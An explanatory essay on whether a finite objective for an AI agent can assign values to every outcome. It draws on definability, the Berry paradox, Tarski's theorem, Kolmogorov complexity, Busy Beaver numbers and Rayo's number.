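# Whether a finite objective can refer to every outcome an AI agent could value

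## What it means for an objective to refer to an outcome

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to do well by some objective, which may be a reward function, a utility function, or any other ranking of outcomes. Programmers may write the objective as a formula or a program, or a training process may leave it stored as numbers in a computer's memory. Either way, it takes up finitely many symbols. The possible outcomes can be far more numerous, or even infinite. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a function meant to grade every state of the universe would need a value for more than a googolplex of arrangements of elementary particles, where a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards, an agent can run forever, so even a world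 with only two states allows infinitely many different futures.

A finite objective can name only finitely many outcomes one by one, but it can use a single rule to give a value to infinitely many. The rule "more is better", for example, is three words long and applies to any quantity of anything. Whether the limit on names matters depends on what the objective would need the names for. Much confusion about whether a finite objective can refer to every outcome comes from leaving "refer to" undefined.

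### The vocabulary

An outcome is whatever the objective evaluates. It can be a number, a state of the world, or a history, which is the full and possibly endless sequence of the agent's actions and observations. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) loosely define an objective as anything that, given an environment, ranks the agent's policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The ranking must be able to compare any two policies, and if policy A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C. Most objectives assign values to histories and rank policies by the average value each is expected to produce.

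An objective is written in a specification language, which consists of symbols, a grammar for combining them, and an interpretation that fixes what the combinations stand for. The description length of an expression is the number of symbols or bits in it. An object can be much longer than its shortest description. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the example of a string of ten thousand 1s, which fills several pages when written out but can be produced by a one-line program that prints "1" ten thousand times and stops. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

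An object is definable in a language if some finite expression, under the interpretation being used, fits that object and nothing else. It is computable if some program halts and outputs the object or, if the object has endless digits, an approximation to any requested precision. The number π is both. Tsirelson (2019) points out in *Can each number be specified by a finite text?* that every computable number is definable. However, some definable numbers are not computable.

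### Naming, covering, telling apart, working out

To name an outcome is to give a description that fits it and no other. Before writing "the x such that", one must show that such an x exists and that there is only one. Tsirelson gives two examples that fail this test: "the real number whose square is 2", because both √2 and −√2 fit, and "the real number whose square is −2", because no real number fits. Similarly, "the best possible outcome" does not name an outcome if two outcomes tie for first place, or if for every outcome there is a better one.

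An objective covers an outcome by a rule when a general rule assigns that outcome a value, whether or not the outcome has a name. It distinguishes two outcomes when it assigns them different values. Someone, usually the agent, may also have to compute the value, which requires a program that finishes.

Suppose an agent makes paperclips, and its objective is the rule "n paperclips are worth n". Each outcome is a whole number of paperclips. The rule is one line long, but it assigns a value to every outcome, and no two outcomes get the same value. The value is trivial to work out because it equals the number of paperclips. Yet the rule doesn't name any particular outcome, such as 4,812 paperclips, because it contains the letter n and no numerals.

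The number 4,812 comes from the outcome. When the agent has made 4,812 paperclips, or is considering it, the agent substitutes that number for n. The rule still needs some description of the outcome as input, in a form it can take, and for a very large outcome that input could be very long. But the agent's model of the world has to supply this description, and only for the outcomes the agent actually considers, so the objective stays one line long however many outcomes there are.

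A table instead lists outcomes one at a time with a value beside each, so it covers only the outcomes it names. A table for the paperclip objective would have to stop at some number, and the agent would have no guidance beyond it. Even when the number of outcomes is finite, tables quickly become too long to be practical. *Preference Representation* (Endriss, 2009), a lecture on languages for writing down preferences, includes a finite rule similar to the paperclip one, in which a bundle of goods is worth the number of items in it. A table needs a line for every bundle whose value isn't zero, which means 1,023 lines for ten goods and more than a billion for thirty. Giving each good a weight of 1 and adding up the weights takes only ten lines for ten goods and thirty for thirty.

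One advantage of the table is that it can hold any assignment of values to a finite set of outcomes, even an arbitrary one. A rule is short only when the values follow a pattern.

Ordinary objectives in reinforcement learning are built like the paperclip rule. In the most common kind, the agent gets a reward at each step that depends only on the state it was in, the action it took and the state it landed in. The value of a history is the sum of these rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. In a world with two states and two actions there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible steps, so eight rewards and γ settle the value of every endless history. If each step pays 1 and γ is one half, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which comes to 2. Nobody had to list the histories. (The eight rewards do need finite descriptions of their own, which the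 formalism, since it allows any real number, does not guarantee.)

The paperclip rule gives each of its outcomes a value, distinguishes between them and makes their values easy to compute, but not every rule does all three. Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009), in *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals*, use a rule on which a bundle is worth 1 if it contains anything and 0 if it is empty. Every bundle gets a value, but a single nail and a full toolbox get the same one. That is not a defect if the owner is indifferent between them, because an objective only has to distinguish outcomes that differ in value. The complaint that a finite objective "cannot distinguish" two outcomes therefore has force only if there was a reason to prefer one of them.

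A rule can also give every outcome a definite value even though no program can compute all of those values. Tsirelson describes a polynomial equation in ten unknowns. If the first unknown is fixed at a whole number N, no program can correctly decide for every N whether the equation has a solution in which the other nine are positive whole numbers. Suppose an objective gives outcome N a value of 1 if there is a solution and 0 if there isn't. This objective is finite and covers every outcome. An agent that searches for a solution will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise the search will continue forever without showing that there is none. The agent can't set a reliable cut-off in advance either, because any limit a program could calculate from N, even a tower of exponentials, is below the smallest solution for some N.

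### Definable in which language?

We can only say whether an objective can refer to an outcome once we specify the language the objective is written in. For example, a googolplex takes eleven characters to write in a notation with powers, 10^(10^100), but in decimal it takes 10¹⁰⁰ + 1 digits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Similarly, an outcome whose description is too long to write down in one language may be easy to describe in another.

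Description length is mostly not arbitrary if we measure it in a general-purpose programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that anyone with a compiler that translates Java into LISP, for example, can turn the shortest Java program for an object into a LISP program by putting the compiler in front. The LISP description is longer by at most the length of the compiler, which is the same for every object. This limit doesn't apply to decimal notation, which isn't a programming language and can't abbreviate "and so on for another 10¹⁰⁰ zeros". The limit is also weak for any single object, since the constant may be larger than the description itself, but it becomes informative as the objects grow.

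Objectives show the same dependence. The earlier rule that a bundle is worth 1 unless it is empty can be written as a list of weighted conditions, where a bundle's value is the sum of the weights of the conditions it meets. If the language has the word "not", two entries are enough, 1 for every bundle and −1 for a bundle that contains none of the goods. If the language allows only conditions of the form "contains this and this and this", the list for two goods needs 1 for the first, 1 for the second and −1 for both together, so that a bundle with both is still worth 1. Uckelman and colleagues prove that the list for n goods needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 entries, which is 1,048,575 for twenty goods. Both languages can express every possible objective over the bundles, and they differ only in how many entries some objectives need.

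Sometimes a richer language can describe something that a poorer one cannot describe at any length. Take the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the usual logical words ("and", "not", "there exists"). In this language √2 is definable, as the positive number whose product with itself is 2, but the number e, about 2.718, is not. If we add the property of being a natural number (1, 2, 3 and so on) to the vocabulary, e becomes definable. Tsirelson points out that the poorer language can define each natural number but not the property of being one. Someone restricted to it could name 1, 2, 3 and so on for as long as they liked, but could not write the rule "worth 1 if it is a natural number, otherwise 0". So a language that can name each outcome may still be unable to express a rule that covers them all. The paperclip rule, by contrast, covers every number without naming any.

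Languages built for reinforcement learning differ in the same way. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 of them and found five that can each express a task the other four cannot. Showing that an objective cannot be written in one of these languages therefore does not show that it cannot be written in any language.

What an objective refers to depends as much on how its symbols are interpreted as on the symbols themselves. The string "101" means a hundred and one in decimal and five in binary. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a more worrying example. An agent that uses classical physics has the objective of keeping a region at a given temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The objective is written exactly as before,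 but it may no longer assign a value to anything.

De Blanc's remedy is to translate between the agent's old model and its new one. In his toy example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five squares. A program looks for a mapping from the five squares to the four, using probabilities where there is no exact match, so that each model predicts the other as well as possible. The best mapping it found sends the new right end to the old right end and splits the middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The old values carry over sensibly, with 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it requires too much computation for large models. But it shows that an objective can be extended to outcomes its author had no words for, if something connects the old vocabulary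 to the new.

### Where the disagreements lie

Arguments about what a finite objective can refer to usually depend on a stand, often an unstated one, on at least one of these questions:

- whether description length has a limit, since a cap leaves only finitely many names (the Berry paradox, about the smallest number that no short phrase describes, starts from such a cap);
- whether the language is fixed, or may grow when it turns out to lack a word;
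- whether the outcomes are infinite in number or merely astronomically many, with uncountable sets as the hardest case;
- whether descriptions must be computable, or may fix values that no program can find;
- whether the vocabulary fits the world, now and after the agent learns more physics;
- whether an objective must describe outcomes at all, given that, as Subramani and colleagues note, a reward model can train a simulated robot to do backflips where writing the reward by hand is hard but judging attempts is easy.

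## The Berry paradox

The Berry paradox arises from the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters". English has 26 letters, so ignoring spaces, there are 26 + 26² + … + 26⁵⁹ strings of fewer than sixty letters, or about 3 × 10⁸³. (Spaces would raise the count but keep it finite.) Each string defines at most one positive integer. There are infinitely many positive integers, so some have no definition that short, and one of those must be the smallest. The phrase seems to define that integer, but the phrase has only 57 letters, so the integer is both definable and not definable in under sixty letters.

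G. G. Berry, a junior librarian at Oxford's Bodleian Library, suggested the puzzle to Bertrand Russell, who published it and credited him. Russell's 1908 version, quoted in MathWorld's *Berry Paradox*, concerns "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables", which itself has eighteen syllables. In his letter, Berry asked instead about the first ordinal that no finite number of words can name. This is an infinite ordinal, which numbers a position that comes after all the finite ones in a sequence.

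For whole numbers, the paradox needs the limit on phrase length. Every positive integer has a decimal numeral, which is a finite phrase that defines it, so there is no "smallest positive integer not definable in any finite phrase". Real numbers can have endless decimals, and for them a paradox arises without any limit on length. Jules Richard published it in 1905. His argument starts with a list of all the finite phrases that define real numbers. It then defines a new number with 0 before the decimal point, whose nth decimal digit is one more than the nth decimal digit of the nth number on the list, or 1 if that digit is 8 or 9. The new number differs from every number on the list, so it isn't on the list. Yet this description is a finite text that seems to define it.

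Richard blamed a vicious circle. His definition refers to the collection of all definable real numbers, and the new number would belong to that collection. The mathematician Henri Poincaré generalized this into a ban on defining an object by referring to a collection that contains it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic*, Poincaré used the ban to reject Russell's logical definition of the natural numbers, but standard set theory allows definitions of the kind he objected to. The usual diagnosis today is narrower and concerns the word "definable".

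### Definable, but in which language?

No rule of English settles which strings of letters define a number, so the first step is to replace English with a language where the question has an exact answer. Logicians usually use the language of arithmetic, which has symbols for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and equality, along with the logical words and variables that stand for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma*, Salehi (2020) says that a formula φ(x) defines the number n when the sentence "for every x, φ(x) holds if and only if x = n" is true. For instance, "x + x = 4" defines 2.

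With this definition, the counting argument is sound. Only finitely many formulas have fewer than k symbols, so for every k there is a least number, b, that none of them defines. The existence of b is not paradoxical in itself. The contradiction returns only if some arithmetical formula with fewer than k symbols means "x is the least number that no formula with fewer than k symbols defines".

Such a formula would have to deal with formulas and truth, neither of which is a number. Kurt Gödel showed how to give each formula a code number, much as a computer stores each character as a number, so that "this formula has fewer than k symbols" becomes a statement about numbers. The obstacle is truth, which the formula has to deal with because Salehi's definition of "defines" contains the word "true".

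The formula would need another formula that holds of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem, published in 1933, shows that there is none. The textbook proof uses the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), but Salehi also sets out a proof that uses Berry's. Suppose there were a formula for truth. Then we could write a formula, with variables x and v, meaning "x is the least number that no formula with fewer than v symbols defines". Let ℓ be the number of symbols in it, and set v equal to 6 × ℓ. In Salehi's notation the numeral for ℓ takes about 4ℓ symbols, so the completed formula has a little over 5ℓ symbols, which is less than 6ℓ. It would therefore define a number that no formula with fewer than 6ℓ symbols defines, which is a contradiction, so there is no formula for truth. Multiplying by 6 lets the formula refer to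 a number larger than its own length, as the five-letter word "sixty" does in the English phrase.

So the Berry phrase belongs to a metalanguage, which is a language for stating what the expressions of another language refer to, and not to the language it describes. In the metalanguage, "the least number not definable in arithmetic in fewer than k symbols" is a valid description of b, and it may well be short. This is not a contradiction, because b can have a short definition in the metalanguage and only long ones in arithmetic, such as its own numeral. Rayo's number, which won a contest to name the largest number, relies on a metalanguage description of this kind.

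Tarski's theorem applies to arithmetic and to any other language that has the word "not", gives every sentence either "true" or "false", and can encode and discuss its own sentences. The theorem allows a stronger language to define truth for a weaker one. Set theory, for example, can define which sentences of arithmetic are true, but not which of its own sentences are. The theorem also allows every whole number to have a name, but a language of this kind has no general formula for the relation between its own names and the things they name.

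### Can a language contain its own reference relation?

Tarski avoided the liar paradox by arranging languages in levels. The lowest level has no word for truth, and each higher level has a word for truth that applies only to sentences at lower levels. Nobody can write the liar sentence in this hierarchy, because it would have to apply a word for truth to itself. The hierarchy also blocks the Berry paradox, because "definable" at one level covers only definitions from lower levels.

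The philosopher Saul Kripke objected in 1975 that this bans too much. In his example, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), Nixon says that everything Jones said about Watergate is true, and Jones says that most of what Nixon said about Watergate is false. Each claim covers the other, so each would have to sit at a higher level than the other, which the hierarchy doesn't allow. Yet people often make such claims, usually without creating a paradox. These two are paradoxical only if everything else Jones said about Watergate is true and exactly half of Nixon's other statements about it are false.

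Kripke instead uses a single language whose word "true" gets its meaning in stages. At the start, "true" applies to nothing, and a sentence that uses it has no truth value unless the rest of the sentence settles the matter. ("Snow is white or the liar sentence is true" is true because its first half is.) At the next stage, "true" applies to the sentences that came out true at the first stage, and "not true" applies to those that came out false. This gives more sentences a value, and the process continues, past all the finite stages if necessary, until a further stage would add nothing. At that point, a sentence is true exactly when the sentence that calls it true is true, and the liar sentence still has no value. If Jones told one plain falsehood about Watergate, Nixon's claim comes out false at an early stage.

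Kripke's theory of truth is consistent with Tarski's theorem, which concerns languages where every sentence is true or false, because Kripke allows sentences that are neither. Since "defines" depends on "true", the same approach would presumably leave it undetermined whether the Berry phrase defines anything.

The main complaint against Kripke's theory is that the language can't describe its own gaps. For example, it can't express the correct claim that the liar sentence has no truth value. If it could, someone could write "this sentence is either false or without a value", which would recreate the paradox. Logicians call this a revenge problem. Kripke himself conceded that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us", because describing the gaps requires a metalanguage.

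Other proposals let the liar sentence be both true and false, or let its value flip forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in 2024, reports no agreed solution. If an objective has to give every outcome a definite value, a word that leaves gaps is risky, because an outcome whose value depends on a gap would get no value. The alternative is to keep words like "true" and "defines" one level above whatever they apply to.

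### Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed

The dispute over truth doesn't affect two theorems that mathematicians have extracted from the Berry paradox. Both replace "definable" with something mechanical.

In his 1993 lecture *The Berry Paradox*, Chaitin replaces English phrases with programs for a fixed general-purpose computer. A program specifies a number if it prints only that number and then halts. This definition is exact, unlike "definable in English", so every number has a definite Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies it. However, no program can compute this complexity for every number.

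The proof turns the Berry phrase into a program. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any number. A second program could contain a whole number n, use the first program to check 1, 2, 3 and so on, and print the first number whose complexity is above n. Such a number exists because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer. Apart from n, the second program has a fixed length of c bits, and writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits. So a program of about log₂ n + c bits prints a number that, by assumption, no program of n bits or fewer can print.

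This is a contradiction once n is at least log₂ n + c, which is true for every large enough n because log₂ n grows more slowly than n. If c is 1,000, then n = 1,011 is enough. The number 1,011 takes ten bits to write, so a program of 1,010 bits would print a number that no program of 1,011 bits or fewer can print. A longer program for computing complexity would make c larger, but a larger n would produce the same contradiction. So no program can compute complexity.

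Running every program from the shortest upwards until one prints a given number is not a reliable way to find the number's complexity, because some of the shorter programs never halt. Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another will halt. If a 500-bit program prints the number, the number's complexity is at most 500 bits, but a 300-bit program that is still running may print the same number next year, or never.

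Chaitin's own theorem is about proof. Given a set of axioms and a mechanical test for whether a proof is valid, a program can go through all possible proofs in order of size until it finds one showing that some particular number needs a program of at least N bits. It then prints that number. This program is also only log₂ N + c bits long, where c now depends on the axioms. So if the axioms prove nothing false, then for large enough N they can't prove that any particular number has complexity of at least N, even though all but finitely many numbers do.

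An objective can run into this limit directly. The rule "a string of bits is worth its Kolmogorov complexity" is one line long and gives every string a value, yet no agent can compute all the values, and an agent that reasons from fixed axioms can't prove that any particular string is worth more than a certain amount. An agent can still pursue such an objective successfully, even when it can't check how well it has done. If it tosses a fair coin a million times and writes down the results, the chance that the string has a complexity below 999,980 is less than one in a million, because there are too few programs that short to produce more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

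### Boolos's proof of incompleteness

Chaitin recalls phoning Gödel in 1974 to describe his proof from the Berry paradox. Gödel, whose own incompleteness theorem had used the liar paradox, replied, "It doesn't matter which paradox you use." The logician George Boolos thought the choice did matter. *Una demostración del Teorema de Incompletitud de Gödel* (Boolos 1989), the Spanish edition of his proof, uses the Berry phrase to derive Gödel's theorem in the form that no algorithm outputs every true statement of arithmetic and no false ones.

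Let M be any algorithm that outputs no false statements. Boolos says that a formula F(x) names the number n if M outputs the sentence "for every x, F(x) holds if and only if x = n". This is Salehi's definition with "M outputs the sentence" in place of "the sentence is true". This change makes the proof work because arithmetic can describe what an algorithm outputs, using code numbers, but can't describe what is true.

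Boolos's language has 16 basic symbols, so there are at most 16ⁱ formulas with i symbols. Whatever limit we set on length, some numbers are therefore not named by any formula shorter than that limit. Let A(x, y) be the formula for "x is the least number that no formula with fewer than y symbols names", and let k be the number of symbols in A. Let F(x) be the formula "there is a y such that y = 10 × k and A(x, y)".

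F has 2k + 24 symbols, which is fewer than 10k because k is greater than 3. The numeral for 10 takes 11 of them, because Boolos writes it as a zero with ten "add one" signs in front. The numeral for k likewise takes k + 1, A takes k, and the remaining parts take 12.

Let n be the least number that no formula with fewer than 10k symbols names. F is true only of n, but it has fewer than 10k symbols, so it can't name n. M therefore never outputs the true sentence "for every x, F(x) holds if and only if x = n". The same argument works for any other M that outputs no falsehoods. F is true of its number without naming it, which is strange but consistent, whereas the Berry phrase in English both defines its number and fails to define it.

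Some readers praised Boolos's proof for being short. He replied in a follow-up letter that, once the coding of formulas is in place, a proof close to Gödel's own is even shorter. He was interested in the Berry paradox because it reveals a different reason why algorithms miss truths.

### What the paradox implies for objectives

The counting step in the paradox applies to any objective of limited length. A 1,000-bit objective contains 500,500 stretches of consecutive bits, so even if each stretch named a different outcome, the objective would name only 500,500 outcomes. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 texts of up to n bits, counting the empty one. If each names at most one outcome, all other outcomes have no name of n bits or fewer. This holds in any language written in bits, although which outcomes lack such a name depends on the language.

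If definitions can be any length, every whole number has one, because each has a numeral. Whether or not length is limited, a rule can cover all the outcomes. Let b again be the least number that no arithmetical formula with fewer than k symbols defines, where k is a million. The earlier rule, "n paperclips are worth n", makes b paperclips worth b, which is more than b − 1 paperclips are worth and less than b + 1 are. The rule's author didn't need to define b or know that it exists, since an agent with b paperclips can count them.

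The paradox therefore doesn't show that a finite objective must leave some outcomes without a value. That conclusion requires the further premise that an objective has to name whatever it values. A table does have to name each outcome, but a rule can assign a value to an outcome without naming it.

The counting argument limits rules only in which outcomes they can rank strictly first. For example, the objective "exactly 4,812 paperclips are worth 1, and any other number is worth 0" ranks 4,812 paperclips above every other outcome. Each text, read in one fixed language, can rank at most one outcome strictly first. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 texts of up to n bits, so if there are more outcomes than that, at least one is not ranked strictly first by any objective that short. This limit matters to someone who wants an agent to produce one exact, irregular outcome, but much less to someone who wants more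 of a good thing, because a rule that always values more paperclips over fewer has no top-ranked outcome.

Tarski's theorem separately restricts the vocabulary an objective can use. Suppose an objective reads "make as many paperclips as the least number not definable in this language in fewer than a million symbols". If "this language" is the one the objective is written in, and that language meets the conditions of Tarski's theorem, the words can't mean what they appear to mean, and the agent has no target. The author can repair the objective by writing it in a metalanguage and making "definable" refer to the language below it. Few people would want such an objective, but the more natural idea of rewarding an agent for making only true statements runs into the same difficulty if the agent's statements can include "what I am now saying is not true". Wei Dai has also used a Berry-style construction,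 about probabilities instead of names, to argue against a universal prior.

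## Naming very large numbers

The Berry phrase describes the smallest number that no short text names. The number of short texts limits how large that number can be in any language. The largest number that a short text can name has no limit that holds for every language, and it grows very quickly as the language gets stronger.

### From digits to arrows

In decimal notation, six digits can name numbers up to 999,999, and each further digit multiplies that range by ten. *My Big Numbers talk at Festivaletteratura* (Aaronson, 2017) puts the physical limit on the number of bits in any computation in our universe at about 10¹²², so nobody will ever write out a numeral longer than that. Notation with powers can still name numbers whose decimal numerals would be longer, such as 10^(10^200).

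The computer scientist Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation goes further by turning repetition into a new operation. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 3↑3 = 3³ = 27. Two arrows stand for a tower of powers, with the second number giving the tower's height:

3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.

Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), which is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A tower of four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, and a tower of five has more digits than the universe could store.

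We can still know some things about numbers too large to write out in digits. Kornai's *Explicit Finitism* considers 2↑↑↑4, a tower of 65,536 twos. The standard methods can't find its first ten digits, or even how many digits it has. But if we divided it by 7, the 33rd digit after the decimal point would certainly be 5. When successive powers of 2 are divided by 7, the remainders repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 1. The exponent here is one more than a multiple of 3, so the remainder is 2. The fractional part is therefore 2/7, or 0.285714285714…, whose 33rd digit is 5.

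### The Busy Beaver function

A program with unlimited time and memory could print any number written with arrows. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó described a function that grows too fast for any program to compute.

His function uses Turing machines, which are simple idealized computers. A machine has n internal states, an endless tape of cells that each contain 0 or 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. For each combination of a state and a symbol under the head, an instruction either halts the machine or specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. An n-state machine is therefore a table of 2n instructions. If we start every n-state machine on a tape of 0s, some halt and the others run forever. The Busy Beaver value BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes. This maximum exists because there are only finitely many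 n-state machines.

BB outgrows every computable function. Let f be any function that a program can compute. For each number m, we can build a machine that writes m on its tape, computes f(m), counts down from f(m) to zero and halts. Writing m takes at most a few states for each binary digit of m, and everything else takes a number of states that doesn't depend on m. Since m has only about log₂ m binary digits, the machine has fewer than m states once m is large enough. It runs for more than f(m) steps, and allowing more states never lowers the maximum number of steps, so BB(m) > f(m) for every large enough m. BB therefore isn't computable, because if it were, we could take f to be BB and get BB(m) > BB(m), which is impossible.

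People can still work out individual values of the Busy Beaver function. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that BB(5) = 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that halts after exactly that many steps in 1989, and a year later another researcher predicted that nobody would ever prove that no halting five-state machine runs longer. The proof had to show that every other five-state machine either halts no later or never halts.

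There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, which the collaboration cut to 181,385,789 by skipping redundant ones. Programs called deciders then determined whether almost all of these halt. A typical decider looks for a set of situations (each a state, a head position and the tape's contents) that includes the machine's starting point and contains no halting situation, and where every step from inside the set stays inside it. A machine with such a set can't halt. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, including one that settles into a loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The contributors, most of whom had no academic post, finished in 2024 with a proof that the software Coq checks line by line.

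Nobody knows BB(6). In 2022 the best lower bound was a tower of fifteen 10s. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that an anonymous contributor broke the record in June 2025 and again nine days later. Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* gives the second bound as 2↑↑(2↑↑(2↑↑9)), which is more than 2↑↑↑5. So a table of twelve instructions can specify a number far above 3↑↑↑3. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, which Busy Beaver researchers maintain, still listed this bound as the record in autumn 2026, with 1,303 six-state machines undecided on 30 October. Deciding whether some of these machines halt means solving number problems of a kind that mathematicians generally find very hard.

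### Where set theory gives out

Larger values of BB are harder to determine because a machine with enough states can search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false. Someone who knew BB(25) could in principle run this machine for that many steps, and if it hadn't halted by then, the conjecture would be true.

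A machine can also search for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard system of axioms in which mathematicians can formalize nearly all of their proofs. The machine goes through all the proofs in ZF and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove that it does, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose the machine has n states. If ZF could prove that BB(n) is a particular number k, it could also prove that the machine is still running after k steps and so never halts. Therefore ZF can't prove the value of BB(n).

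*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented the first explicit machine whose behavior ZF can't settle, which had 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, others had cut the number to 432 by August 2025, and Vladimir Reshetnikov reached 215 on 21 October 2026. The wiki links to a computer-checkable proof of the latest result, written with help from the AI model Claude, but cites no paper. Since the value of BB(5) is provable, the first value that ZF can't settle is in the range from BB(6) to BB(215). Aaronson conjectured that it comes no later than BB(20), and after the 2025 bounds on BB(6) he wondered whether it might be BB(7), BB(8) or BB(9).

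Axioms also matter when naming a large number with a short program. *Naming the largest number* (Simmons, 2018) suggests a program that goes through all proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols in some axiom system, finds every program that these proofs show to halt, and prints the largest number those programs output. The program is short because it only has to contain the number 10¹⁰⁰ and the axioms. A program of about the same length can print a larger number if it uses stronger axioms. The best possible program of a given length would print a larger number than either, but Simmons argues that it would look like a nearly random string of symbols, so no one could understand why its number is the largest.

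### Rayo's number

In 2007 the philosophers Agustín Rayo and Adam Elga held a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, taking turns to name ever larger numbers. Rayo won with the smallest number greater than every number that an expression of first-order set theory can name in at most a googol (10¹⁰⁰) symbols. This language has variables that stand for sets, symbols for "is a member of" and "equals", and the logical words. Nearly all of mathematics can be translated into it, including the definition of BB, with particular sets representing the whole numbers. BB(10¹⁰⁰) and even BB(BB(10¹⁰⁰)) therefore have names far shorter than a googol symbols, so Rayo's number is larger than both.

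The words "greater than every" are essential. The philosopher Roy Cook left them out in *Really big numbers* (2017), a post on Oxford University Press's blog, and so described the least number that no such expression names. Several readers pointed out that this number is far smaller, because each text names at most one number. If the language has ten symbols, there are about 1.1 × 10^(10^100) texts of up to a googol symbols, so the least unnamed number is at most slightly more than a googolplex. Cook agreed, and left the mistake in place to show how much a small change of wording can matter.

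Rayo's phrase resembles Berry's, since it uses a few words to describe a number that has no name of a googol symbols or fewer. It isn't paradoxical, because it belongs to a metalanguage and refers to names in first-order set theory. Tarski's theorem implies that first-order set theory can't define in general what its own expressions name, so Rayo wrote the formal version in second-order set theory, a stronger language that also has variables for collections of sets.

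First-order set theory can name Rayo's number too, but only in more than a googol symbols. Simmons proves that for any n, the phrase "the largest number that a term of at most n symbols names" has a translation in set theory of at most a constant times n symbols. This is consistent with Tarski's theorem, which rules out a single formula that covers expressions of every length. A formula can cover expressions up to a fixed length, but it has to get longer as that length increases.

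### The limit belongs to a language and a length

A language with a finite alphabet has only finitely many texts within a given length limit, so there is a largest number, M, that those texts can name. The same language can usually name M + 1 with a few more symbols, and a language with an extra symbol for M can name M + 1 within the original limit. Every whole number can therefore be named in some language, and "the largest nameable number" is undefined until we specify both a language and a length limit.

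New symbols differ greatly in how much they increase the numbers a language can name. Cook tried to beat Rayo's number by adding a googol of new symbols to set theory, each standing for the Rayo-style number of the language as it was before that symbol was added. A reader called Tomi objected that anyone can replace each new symbol with its definition in the original language. This makes the text longer, but Tomi estimated that the enlarged language with a limit of a googol symbols can't name larger numbers than the original with a limit of about (10¹⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰) symbols. Cook wasn't yet convinced. Simmons's theorem supports Tomi, however, because it guarantees that the first of these definitions exists and isn't much longer than a googol symbols.

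Adding a symbol for something that a language can't already express lets short texts name much larger numbers. Let F(n) be the least number greater than every number that first-order set theory names in at most n symbols, so that Rayo's number is F(10¹⁰⁰). If we add a symbol for "true in first-order set theory", one short formula defines F for every n. We can then name F(F(10¹⁰⁰)) in a short text, whereas the old language would need more than F(10¹⁰⁰) symbols to name it.

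### Do such definitions pick out a number?

Decimal numerals are uncontroversial, but using stronger languages requires assuming more about what exists. Some finitists object even to arrow notation. Kornai limits the set of numbers to those that a computer with 2⁵¹² bytes of storage could handle. He thinks this is more storage than the universe can provide. He also thinks a tower of 65,536 twos falls outside the set if knowing a number means being able to compute all its digits. His theory leads to a version of the Berry paradox, because "the first integer outside the set" is a short description. He replies that this integer exists but we lack the resources to compute it.

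Other finitists accept every whole number but not completed infinite collections. They can accept BB(5), whose value has been proved, but may question whether BB(n) has a definite value for every n, since the definition assumes that every machine either halts or runs forever. *Securing Arithmetical Determinacy* (2024) discusses the related problem that the usual first-order axioms for arithmetic also fit structures with extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary whole numbers. In some of these structures, the machine that searches ZF for a contradiction "halts" after one of these extra numbers of steps. If nothing in our use of the word "finite" excludes such structures, then "halts" has no definite meaning, and neither does BB.

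Rayo's number also requires the assumption that there is one definite universe of sets. Set theory's standard axioms don't settle the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The expression "1 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 2" therefore names 1 in some universes and 2 in others. Some expressions close to the googol limit may similarly name an enormous number in one universe and a small one in another, in which case Rayo's number would vary too. Set-theoretic pluralists think that many universes are equally legitimate, so for them Rayo's phrase may not pick out a single number. Predicativists, who share Poincaré's objection to circular definitions, typically accept the whole numbers, and so can accept BB, but they don't accept the full universe of sets. Aaronson treats BB as well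 defined but denies that Rayo's number is, because it depends on which infinite sets "really exist".

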